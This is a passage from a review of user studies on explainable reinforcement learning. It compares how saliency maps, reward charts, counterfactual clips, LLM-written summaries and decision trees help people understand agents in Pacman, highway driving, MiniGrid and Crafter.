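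Among people who saw random clips, those who also saw maps scored lower at picking objects than those who did not. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and found p = 0.965. A test for a decline would have given about 0.035. Since they had not predicted a decline and ran many other tests, this is only weak evidence that maps can make an uninformative clip harder to interpret.

The main weakness is that the agents differed in their rewards. All three mostly attended to Pacman's surroundings, so their saliency maps could look similar, but the object task rewarded people for recognising the agents' different goals. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that agents differing in some other way might be a better test of saliency maps. For example, one agent could see only the squares next to it and another could see the whole board.

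### Why the maps did worse than the charts

Reward charts have generally done better than saliency maps in these experiments, but only Anderson and colleagues compared the two directly. They do not report a significant difference between the group with charts and the group with maps. The other evidence against maps comes from comparing separate studies, which also differed in their games and questions.

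One possible reason is that researchers have mostly asked about goals and preferences, which suits the charts. If so, maps would do better on questions such as whether an agent had noticed a pedestrian. The Pacman descriptions give this some support, since people with maps were better at saying what information the agents used.

The maps might also have helped people if they had been easier to read. Huber and colleagues laid their maps over moving video, and one participant found the green areas hard to see. Anderson and colleagues showed still maps that marked whole objects, and gave people up to eight minutes for most decisions. The effect of their maps was still not significant, although the p-value of 0.086 was almost the same as for the strategy descriptions in Pacman.

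People also need to know what a highlighted area means. In pilot studies for the Pacman experiment, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. The 17 people with AI training who completed the agent-choosing task seemed to benefit more from the maps, but each of the four groups contained only four or five of them. Huber and colleagues suspect that maps suit engineers better than ordinary users.

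Finally, the particular maps may be at fault. The Pacman maps barely distinguished between actions. Anderson and colleagues calculated a separate set for every reward bar of every action, which avoids that problem in principle but gives people more to look at. The studies don't show which of these possible reasons is right. To find out, researchers could show the same maps on still images and on video, and ask the same people about both the agent's goals and the information it uses.

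### Outcomes and reward charts on the highway

In their 2023 study, Amitai and colleagues combined reward charts with COViz, which shows the agent's chosen path alongside the path that would have followed its second-best action. They left out saliency maps, partly because of the Pacman results. People ranked the preferences of three highway agents. These agents had the same rewards for lane changes, speed and the right-most lane as Septon and colleagues' Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused agents.

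The first study had 115 participants after exclusions. Each saw four scenes per agent with COViz, charts, both, or neither. In the second, 49 people used COViz, charts, and both together, with a different agent for each. The table shows the average share of correct comparisons.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward charts | 45% | 48% |
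| COViz and charts | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either explanation alone (p < 0.001), and COViz and the charts did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe all the explanations as better than guessing. For COViz alone and the charts alone, this is true only if people could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in Septon and colleagues' experiment, because guessing would then be right 33% of the time.

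Amitai and colleagues think the combination did best because COViz shows what would have happened and the charts show why the agent preferred one course of action. The clip shows whether a car that changes lanes stays in the right-most one, while the chart shows whether the agent expects more reward from being in that lane or from changing lanes. The gain was largest for the agent with the Good Citizen's rewards, whose preferences were hard to separate because it had to change lanes to reach the lane it valued.

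However, the combined display also contained more reward information than the chart alone. The chart on its own covered only the chosen action, while the combined display had bars for the alternative as well. The Good Citizen example from earlier, with three steps left to drive, shows how much this could matter:

| Expected reward from | Move right now | Speed up first |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 3.00 | 2.70 |
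| Speeding up | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Right-most lane | 21.68 | 13.68 |
| Total | 24.68 | 17.38 |

The first column doesn't show what speeding up is worth, because the agent doesn't speed up. With both columns, the user can see that the agent gives up 1 point for speed to gain 8 more from the lane. No group saw bars for both actions without the clips, so some or all of the combination's advantage could have come from the second set of bars. This is the main weakness of the experiments. In the second study, practice could also have contributed, because participants always saw the combination last. The first study did not have this problem.

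#### When the scenes were less informative

The main experiments used scenes in which the two paths ended in situations of very different value. Amitai and colleagues had also tried selecting scenes by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This worked badly because after one different action the car usually returned to its original course, so the two paths looked almost identical.

They then repeated the study with scenes drawn at random from the agents' driving. When the scenes were informative, COViz, the charts and the combination all helped, with no significant difference between them. When the scenes were less informative, people with only COViz or only the charts did worse than chance, while people with both did better.

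On an open road, for example, the alternative path soon rejoins the real one, and a chart of a routine action may not show how the agent would weigh speed against its preferred lane. When each explanation gives so little information, seeing both may help. But the result for the informative scenes suggests that people don't always need both, because either explanation alone was about as useful there as the combination.

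### When a second explanation adds something

The experiments also allow a rough check of whether two explanations complement each other. In the first highway study, COViz raised accuracy by 11 percentage points over clips alone, and the charts raised it by 14. Accuracy with both was 64%, compared with the 56% expected if the two gains added up.

In Pacman, selecting the clips raised the share of correct choices between agents by 16 percentage points, and adding maps to random clips raised it by 11. If these gains had added up, selected clips with maps would have reached 81%, but they reached only 71%, about the same as selected clips alone. The maps may have helped people learn from uninformative clips, while well-chosen clips already showed which agent played better.

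Neither study tested whether its combined result differed from the sum, so both gaps could be due to chance. Still, they fit the idea that a second explanation should help when it gives users information that they need and that the first leaves out. The reward bars can show why a car changed lanes when the clips are consistent with two motives. A saliency map that marks the area around Pacman adds information, but users may not need it to judge which agent plays better.

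Whether people can connect the two explanations also matters. In the highway environment, the clips and bars showed the same two actions in the same scene. Septon and colleagues' combined condition had no moving clips, so it didn't test this.

In the strategy game, people with both explanations took much longer than anyone else, so some of their better understanding may also come from the extra time they spent thinking about the agent. Researchers could control for this by giving people with a single explanation more scenes to study, until the total time is the same.

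Users may not want the combination even when it helps. In the second highway study, participants gave the most correct answers with the combination, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, people who saw only clips had the highest satisfaction (5.4 out of 7) and the lowest accuracy, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

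### Summaries written by language models

Viewers of policy summaries usually have to find a pattern in the clips themselves. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, used a language model to describe the pattern instead. Their system, SySLLM, uses a program written for each environment to turn what the agent observes and does at every step into text. It then has the language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, summarise the log of many games. If the log is too long, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries.

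The wording of a summary can vary between attempts, so the system generates several. It converts each one into a numerical representation of its meaning and averages these representations. It then picks a summary at a medium distance from the average, because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the farthest too specific.

The user study used a MiniGrid environment where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see a wide area, one could see only a 3 by 3 area, and one acted at random. After exclusions, 192 participants remained. Each watched a two-minute video of either the wide-sighted or the short-sighted agent, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary of that agent. Participants rated the written summary higher on all eight measures, and 75.5% preferred it.

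Participants then matched summaries of the three agents to short videos. Half received only written summaries, and the other half received only HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Both groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. The earlier version of the paper, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir's *SySLLM* (2025), gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39. An odds ratio of 1 would mean equal performance, so neither format was consistently ahead. The written summaries made people significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate.

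The matching test could have hidden a difference between the text and video groups, because everyone had already seen both kinds of summary for one of the agents, as well as two minutes of its play. For that agent, participants in either group could remember the other kind of summary. Participants also had to recognise behaviour on video, which may have favoured video summaries. They did not have to predict what an agent would do in a new situation or explain its priorities.

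Some participants preferred the text because it seemed to explain why the agent acted as it did. But the language model received only a log of observations, actions and rewards, not the agent's Q-values or network, so any reasons in the text were inferred from the agent's behaviour. Milani and colleagues' concern about plausible but invalid commentary applies here too.

Admoni and colleagues checked the summaries against the judgements of six graduate students with experience of training agents. On average, the summaries covered 84% of the points these experts made, and the experts' judgements supported 84% of the points in the summaries, with partial matches counting as half. The experts based their descriptions on two-minute videos, so their agreement is evidence that a summary describes visible behaviour well, but it can't confirm the agent's reasons.

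Of the eight summaries they assessed, the experts gave the highest accuracy score to the one for the random agent in Crafter. This summary criticised the agent for a "lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures", although the agent picks every action at random. It described ineffective behaviour convincingly, but a reader could conclude that the agent had a poor strategy when it had none.

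Text might still make other explanations easier to use. Huber and colleagues planned to add written guidance to their saliency maps. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) offers some evidence for this idea from outside reinforcement learning. In that study, text from a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, across seven kinds of visual explanation. Trust rose by 0.26 points, and people with less experience of such visualisations gained more. These are self-reports, so text that makes a saliency map seem clearer could also make people trust it when they have misunderstood the agent.

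## Experiments that change the question or the behaviour to be explained

An explanation can become more or less useful even when the environment stays the same. Predicting what an agent will do next requires different information from working out what it is trying to achieve, and some goals are easier to recognise than others. The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows both effects in a single game.

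### Four goals and four explanations

The four Ms. Pacman agents received different rewards:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat normal pills | 1 for each normal pill |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | 1 for each power pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | 0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

In each question, participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. There were four kinds of explanation:

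- a video of what the agent did after a similar screen during its training
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the next action.

All 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per explanation and 100 for each combination of explanation and goal.

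| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 44 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

Guessers would be right 25% of the time, and about five in 100 would get at least three right. With 400 answers, guessing usually produces an average between 21% and 29%, so neither the sentence nor the saliency map did detectably better than no information.

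The two explanations of the agent's future behaviour did better than the two of its next action. However, the videos differed from the saliency maps both in the stretch of time they covered and in showing the agent move. No participants simply watched the agent play on from the screen in question, so an ordinary clip might have worked just as well as a video of similar play. Towers had also developed both of the forward-looking methods, so an independent replication would be useful.

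### Each explanation suited a different goal

When shown predicted rewards, participants correctly identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, compared with an average of only about 30% for the other three goals. Towers and colleagues explain the difference by noting that only that agent predicted negative rewards, so participants could identify it without understanding anything else on the chart.

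The charts should also have contained enough information to distinguish some of the other goals. If the forecasts were accurate and the chart did not discount them, the forecast reward would be 0.5 at every step for the agent whose goal was to survive. For the agent whose goal was to eat normal pills, it would be 1 whenever the agent reached a pill and 0 otherwise. But participants could use this pattern only if they knew the reward for each goal and connected those rewards to the chart.

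The reward charts in Septon and colleagues' study avoided this difficulty by naming each component. Such a chart would not have worked here, because a single bar labelled "normal pills" would reveal the answer. As Gyevnar and Towers point out, a goal-identification test restricts how much an explanation can reveal about the goal. The modest result for predicted rewards is therefore only weak evidence about reward charts with named components.

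Participants who read a sentence about the agent's next action identified its goal most often when that goal was to survive. They were right 46.5% of the time, against an average of about 23% for the other three goals. Much of this difference seems to come from a preference for answering "survive". Participants gave that answer 144 times out of 400, so they would have got about 36% of the questions about the surviving agent right even if they had ignored the sentence. A sentence such as "Pacman moves left" fits all four goals.

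When given these sentences, participants took longer on correct answers than on wrong ones (p = 0.029). Towers and colleagues suggest that participants used the time to imagine how the action could serve each goal. But the researchers ran the same test for all four explanations, and this result would not be significant after correcting for four tests.

Participants who watched the videos did better than guessing for every goal, but their accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate power pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate normal pills. They mistook the normal-pill agent for the agent that ate power pills and ghosts 46% of the time. An agent that clears the corridors of normal pills will also run over power pills, and a viewer can't tell from one short video which kind it was trying to eat.

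For the agent whose goal was to lose a life, the videos did slightly worse than the predicted rewards (45% compared with 50.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But across the other three goals, the videos did better by about 26 percentage points, so a study that used only the life-losing agent could have concluded that the two explanations were equally good.

With saliency maps, people's most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think this happened because people and neural networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal, so the maps lead people to choose the wrong one. The pattern is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. If the maps gave no information about the goal, the most common answer for each goal would be wrong three times in four, and all four would be wrong about 32% of the time. A simpler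 explanation is that the maps held little usable information about goals.

### Confidence and ease of use

Participants rated their confidence in each answer. Later, they rated how easily they could identify the goals with each explanation and how well it had helped them understand them. The second column below gives the number of answers that participants marked as "confident" or "very confident".

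| Explanation | Confident answers | Correct among these | Ease (out of 5) | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Confidence predicted accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right, but five answers are too few to draw a conclusion from. With saliency maps, people felt confident about nearly half of their answers, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses.

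For the next-action sentences, accuracy fell as confidence rose, but this trend comes entirely from the two ends of the scale. Five of nine "very unconfident" answers were right, compared with ten of 48 "very confident" ones. In between, accuracy stayed at 29% to 30%. It is safer to conclude that confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy than that higher confidence predicted lower accuracy.

A developer who relied on the ratings would have made poor choices. Users rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the videos for understanding, although its accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. The charts of predicted rewards came second in accuracy but last in every rating. Towers and colleagues note that these charts were the most technical of the explanations, since users had to know what a reward is and how an agent tries to collect it.

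The study had no attention checks after the opening questions, and several participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them. Careless answers would pull every result towards 25% and weaken any link between confidence and accuracy. They can't explain why the videos did better, but the predicted rewards might have done better with more careful participants.

### Understanding a strategy without knowing which agent to choose

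In 2023, Huber, Demmler and colleagues asked the same people two questions about the same three Pacman agents. One agent played for the normal score and earned most from blue ghosts, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned a point for every step it survived.

All 81 participants in the analysis saw five screens for each agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the action the agent chose in each. One group saw only these. The other two groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each screen into an altered one, in which the agent would supposedly act differently. The altered screens came from the new method, GANterfactual-RL, for one of these groups and from an older method for the other.

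Participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent. They earned a point for choosing only the object central to the agent's strategy, though they could also choose Pacman without penalty. The average score out of three was 1.65 with the new method, 1.18 with the older one and 0.80 without altered screens. Scores were significantly higher with the new method than with the older one (p = 0.038) or without altered screens (p = 0.001).

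Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, once to earn the most points and once to survive the longest. On this task, neither method helped. The agents' results over 50 games suggest why:

| Agent | Average score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Survival | 944 | 6,490 |

The survival agent lasted nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as many points. Someone who learns from an altered screen that an agent avoids ghosts can work out that it will live long, but may then assume that it will also score highly, which Huber, Demmler and colleagues say is a common mistake in Pacman. To avoid this mistake, participants needed to know how many points blue ghosts are worth and how often an agent catches them, but the altered screens showed neither.

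Many of the altered screens also failed to produce the intended action. When the researchers fed screens from the new method to the Pacman agents, the agents chose that action only 46% to 59% of the time, depending on the agent. With the older method, they chose it 20% to 28% of the time. If the screens in the user study were typical, roughly half of those from the new method showed a change that would not have had the stated effect.

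People still learned from the pictures, perhaps because the first question was only about which object mattered. When a ghost fades as the user moves the slider, it draws attention to itself, whether or not Pacman would really have turned round. A question about what Pacman would do without the ghost would have been a harder test of the pictures.

Participants were less satisfied with the altered screens. Average satisfaction during the first task was 3.77 out of 5 without them and 3.20 with the older method, a significant difference. For the new method, the researchers tested only whether satisfaction was higher than without altered screens, and found p = 0.996. A test for lower satisfaction would have given about 0.004. Some participants complained of visual artefacts, and one wrote that the pictures would have worked better with fewer artefacts.

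### An agent in an unfamiliar room

A user may also want to know how an agent will behave in situations it did not encounter in training. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, using a MiniGrid world with four connected rooms. Clips of an agent that always starts in the top-left room show only what it does from there. To get more varied clips, the researchers had a second program steer the agent to a random reachable place before the agent's own policy took over.

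They compared these clips with random clips of the agent starting in its usual room, and with clips from that room chosen to include the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. Each participant watched ten clips and then answered ten questions about the agent's behaviour from other starting points. In the first task, participants chose which of three videos showed what the agent would do next. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach its goal.

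| Clips | Correct video | Correct prediction of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random, usual room | 4% | 63% |
| Most certain moments, usual room | 15% | 64% |
| Varied starting points | 36% | 69% |

Participants who saw the varied clips did significantly better in the first task than the other two groups. Guessing would have given 33%, though, so the other groups' poor results are more notable. Those groups had watched the agent succeed from its usual room, but in the test it usually failed. They probably chose the wrong video that showed a program always reaching the goal. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The varied clips seem to have corrected this assumption without teaching people to recognise the agent's real behaviour. With only ten people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain.

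In the second task, the groups did not differ significantly. Participants answered questions about two agents, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom-right. If the questions covered the rooms equally, a person who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

The varied clips in this study should have contained the information participants needed. With ten random starting points and rooms of equal size, a participant had a 94% chance of seeing the agent start in any given room at least once. Participants then had to notice that success depended on the room and remember which room was which. The groups had 17 to 21 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

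### Finding the cause of a failure

The largest benefit in these studies came from a task in which participants had to find out what had gone wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers then changed the environment, which made each agent fail or waste time.

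The agents had a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will look like after an action. Singh and colleagues added a second network that takes an action and the state after it and predicts the state before it. Suppose a user wanted the agent to use the stove, but the agent walked past it. The world model predicts the result of using the stove, and the second network reconstructs the state that should have preceded that result. The user can compare that state with the actual one and see, for instance, that the agent expected the stove two squares to the left.

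In the experiment, 70 people watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse model. All participants then named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right.

| Change to the environment | With pictures | Without pictures |
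|---|---|---|
| Object the recipe does not need removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |

All four differences were statistically significant and would remain so after correction for multiple tests. The people with pictures did not take longer, and they were more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported less mental effort. In this study, unlike in Pacman, the self-reports agreed with the objective measure.

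The hardest case was the one where the missing object was not needed for the recipe. The pictures could show that it was gone, but participants had little reason to think its absence mattered. Even with the explanation, nearly three-quarters of them got the case wrong.

The agents in this study were unusually easy to explain. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each one in a single, unchanging world, so that any change would disrupt its behaviour. This made the participants' task close to spotting the difference between pictures of the original and changed worlds. A snapshot of the original world might have helped them as much as the reverse model's output, but no group received one. An agent trained in many different kitchens could complete the recipe with the stove in several places, so its reverse model might produce a blurred or arbitrary picture. The researchers also did not test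 whether participants could use what they had learned to change the environment and get the behaviour they wanted.

### The right information over the right stretch of time

Gyevnar and Towers order the questions that users ask about an agent by the length of time they cover. The shortest-range questions are about the next action, and the longest-range are about the goal of the whole game. Questions about sub-goals that take a handful of actions, such as crossing the nearest bridge, fall in between. This suggests a simple account of the results so far, in which an explanation helps when it contains the information that the question requires and covers the period that the question is about.

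The account fits most of the Pacman results. The saliency map and the next-action sentence each covered one decision, which is too little to reveal a goal. The altered screens showed which objects an agent responded to, but not how many points it would score. In Crafter, when the agent went wrong, the pictures showed the expected state of the object that participants had to identify.

An explanation can cover a long period even if it takes little time to view. Septon and colleagues' reward charts came with still images but covered the period up to the end of the episode, while their clips covered only 21 states. This may partly explain why the charts were better for ranking an agent's preferences. However, a long horizon is not enough. The plain Q-values in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' MiniGrid study covered just as long a period, but they did not show where the expected reward came from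 and helped little.

Most of these comparisons vary both the type of explanation and the period it covers. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021) comes closer to isolating the period, because the same system explained both single steps and longer stretches of play in text-based games. People rated the two kinds of explanation about equally on most questions, and rated the longer ones significantly higher only for putting an action in the context of the agent's goal. Because these were ratings rather than tests, they show only that people thought the longer explanations gave more context. The longer explanations also got worse in games that offered more possible moves at each point, so even the right period may be harder to explain in some environments than in others.

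Sub-goals are a natural target when an agent takes thousands of actions, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label suitable states by hand. People's impressions are not a safe substitute, because viewers can misread the purpose of behaviour even when they see it over the right period. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn, and found that observers often misjudged which sub-goals an agent was prioritising. One person thought that avoiding furniture was "clearly a primary goal".

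### When the right information did not help

Such an account is easy to fit to known results, so results that contradict it deserve more attention. The best example is *ACTER* (2024), which explains crashes on the simulated highway. It searches for changes to the agent's last few actions that would have prevented the crash, such as slowing down two steps earlier. It gives priority to changes that affect few actions and would still work if the other cars behaved a little differently.

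In the user study, 30 people learned from ten crashes which action the agent should have changed and what it should have done instead. Another 30 learned only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations, identified the action to change, and said how to prevent the crash.

The two groups identified the right action almost equally often (42.6% and 42.2%, a difference of one answer in 270), as the account predicts, because both had received the same information about which actions mattered. The account also predicts that the people who had also seen the better alternatives would be better at preventing the crashes, but they succeeded in 17.0% of cases, compared with 18.5% for the other group. The study is too small to rule out a slight benefit, but it makes a benefit as large as the one in Crafter very unlikely.

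The people who had seen the alternatives nevertheless felt significantly more confident that they understood the agent. They also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. *ACTER* describes the false confidence as worrying, since it could lead people to rely on an agent they don't understand. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped.

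*ACTER* suggests that the task was too complex, because participants had to connect several states and actions with an outcome. Another possible reason is that the information did not apply to new cases. Slowing down two steps earlier prevents one crash, but in the next one there may be a car close behind, and the agent should change lanes instead. In Crafter, people answered questions about the same failure that the pictures explained. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' MiniGrid test, people faced new grids, but what they had learned about blue obstacles still applied. The account should therefore also require that, when the question is about a new case, the explanation contains something that is true of that case as well.

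Researchers could separate the two possible reasons by testing people first on the crashes they had seen explained and then on new ones. People should struggle with both if complexity is the problem, but only with the new crashes if the information doesn't carry over. Explanations that describe general relationships might transfer better. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people who could consult a graph of the causes behind an agent's actions answered more multiple-choice questions correctly, but the paper presents its results as exploratory.

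Even for a single question, such as why an agent failed, the moments that contain the answer can differ between environments. *ACTER* also tested this without participants, on 247 highway crashes and 62 failures on a simulated farm, where a tomato plant often died because the agent did not harvest it in time. Changing one action in a state that the HIGHLIGHTS formula marked as important could prevent 92% of the farm failures but only 23% of the crashes. Changing an action where the agent was most uncertain could prevent 53% of the crashes but none of the farm failures. A HIGHLIGHTS summary could therefore help a user understand why the plant died, but it would more often show the wrong moment to a user asking about a crash.

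## Experiments on how long and how complete an explanation should be

Clips and charts of single decisions leave out most of a policy, whereas a decision tree can show all of it. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree to cross a room containing lava, with the goal always in the top right corner. The agent solved the task consistently, but the researchers could see from the tree that it had learned only to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Someone who had only watched it succeed could have missed this limitation, much as Frost and colleagues' participants expected their agent to do well from every room.

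The drawback of a complete description is its length, which depends on the policy.

### What makes a tree grow

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the state. In the simplest kind, each question, such as "Is the speed above 20?", compares one variable with a fixed number. The answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which is labeled with an action. A tree with six questions has seven leaves, and its depth is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to a leaf.

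*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze, where each move has a 10% chance of going astray. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a decision tree of depth 4, which can have up to 16 leaves. A policy that takes 13.3 steps on average needs a tree of only depth 2, which has at most four leaves. This second policy mostly avoids a staircase-shaped passage in one corner, so its tree doesn't have to specify the right move for each part of the passage.

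The number of leaves grows with the number of distinctions a policy makes, which can be small even in a large environment. On the forty-lane highway imagined earlier, a car that always heads for the right-most lane only has to check whether it is already in that lane.

A simple rule can still need a large tree if the tree's tests don't suit the rule. Suppose speed and the distance to the next car are both whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the agent brakes whenever the speed is greater than the distance. A tree that tests only one variable at a time needs at least 19 leaves to represent this rule, while a tree that can test speed minus distance needs two. Trees that combine variables can be hard to read, though. In one that Marton and colleagues show for balancing a pole on a cart, the first test uses a weighted sum of four measurements.

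### Measured sizes

Marton and colleagues report the average size of their trees, counting both questions and leaves, in five standard control tasks. The numbers of state variables in the table come from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | State variables | Size of tree | Reward with tree | Reward with neural network |
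|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive up a hill) | 2 | 23.4 | 94 | 95 |
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 4 | 39.4 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 55.0 | −57 | 241 |
| Pendulum (swing it upright) | 3 | 56.2 | −323 | −191 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 6 | 78.6 | −80 | −72 |

The trees for Pendulum and Lunar Lander are about the same size, although Lunar Lander has more than twice as many variables. But the Lunar Lander trees control the lander badly, so their size of 55 is not the size of a good policy for that task. Tree size can also overstate how much there is to learn. In one of the paper's Mountain Car trees, the main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, and most of the other questions only adjust how hard to accelerate.

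Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, pruned a decision tree that imitates a neural network. They started with 1,024 leaves and repeatedly removed the branches the agent used least, but undid any cut that reduced the reward too much, because some rarely used branches are crucial. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine control, the average reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32. The rewards varied widely, so the higher reward with 32 leaves than with 126 may be partly luck, but most of the original leaves seem to have added little.

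Andriushchenko and colleagues found larger contrasts in planning problems, where a program computes the policy instead of learning it:

- In a problem with 23,000 states, the tree for an optimal policy had 841 questions. They reduced it to 452.
- In a problem with 1.5 million states, they reduced the tree from 236 questions to 22.
- In a problem with a million states, they found an optimal policy with no questions at all. It takes one fixed action wherever that action is available and picks at random elsewhere. Another tool needed about 393,000 questions to write out a different optimal policy for the same problem.

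Both reduced trees kept about 99% of the optimal performance, but the methods shorten the description by changing the policy. That suits a designer who can use the tree in place of the original agent. If a neural network stays in control, the short tree may describe a different agent that performs about as well, and the tree's action will sometimes differ from the network's.

A similar problem arises when researchers shorten a tree only for display. *ReShap* (2026) shows trees cut to a depth of three for readability, but reports how well the full trees match the agent. A short tree also doesn't help much if readers don't understand the quantities it tests. The *ReShap* trees for Lunar Lander test position, speed and angle, while those for Atari games test 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen.

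Programs can be more compact than trees when behaviour repeats, because they can contain loops. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) studied grid worlds divided into regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. They proved that if the agent can reach its target, the length of the shortest optimal program grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of regions. This is an upper limit, and real programs may be much shorter. They leave open whether a slightly worse policy could have a much shorter program, as it can have a much smaller tree in the slippery maze.

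How much of a tree someone has to read depends on what they want to know. To predict one action, they follow a single path, which takes ten questions in a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves. To find a fault like the one in the lava room, they may have to read the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues measured these two kinds of effort separately for about 40,000 policies, using a computer's running time for working out one action and file size for reading the whole policy. Trees ran faster than small neural networks but could take up more space. The number of state variables was the best predictor of both measures, and none of the simplified policies solved the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 variables. The study had no human readers, so it didn't measure how much harder a longer policy is for a person.

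### Stating only the differences

Building on what the listener already knows can shorten an explanation without changing the policy. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether this helps people. In the study's 20 by 20 maze, a player called Alice moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if her way is blocked. Participants memorised this rule, then used trees to predict the moves of other players. A complete tree gave an action at every leaf, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the player departed from Alice's rule and otherwise referred the reader to Alice.

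Suppose Bob moves like Alice, except that he goes right when his vertical position is above 15 and his horizontal position is below 5. A contrastive tree needs two questions to describe his policy, while a complete tree needs six because it also includes Alice's rule. But if Bob always moves down unless he is blocked, the complete tree needs one question and the contrastive tree needs three. Contrastive trees are therefore shorter only when the two policies have enough in common.

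The researchers generated policies from random logical rules and selected two for each combination of tree sizes. Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five leaves, and large trees had a depth of 5 and nine or ten leaves. Every tree matched its policy in at least 99% of the states tested, so the complete and contrastive trees contained practically the same information for anyone who remembered Alice's rule.

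The researchers recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 each answered eight questions, one with each kind of tree for every combination of sizes. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. The main measure was response time relative to the participant's own average. Participants also rated the difficulty of each question.

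| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete faster (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
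| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |

Accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the four cases. The difference in response times with two large trees is significant whether p is 0.0074, as in the body of the paper, or 0.000074, as in an appendix table. The table is right, because both places give t = −4.33, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00007 with 50 pairs of answers.

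Contrastive trees never did significantly better than complete trees, even when they had about half as many leaves. In that case, contrastive trees led to 46 correct answers out of 50, compared with 42 for complete trees, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

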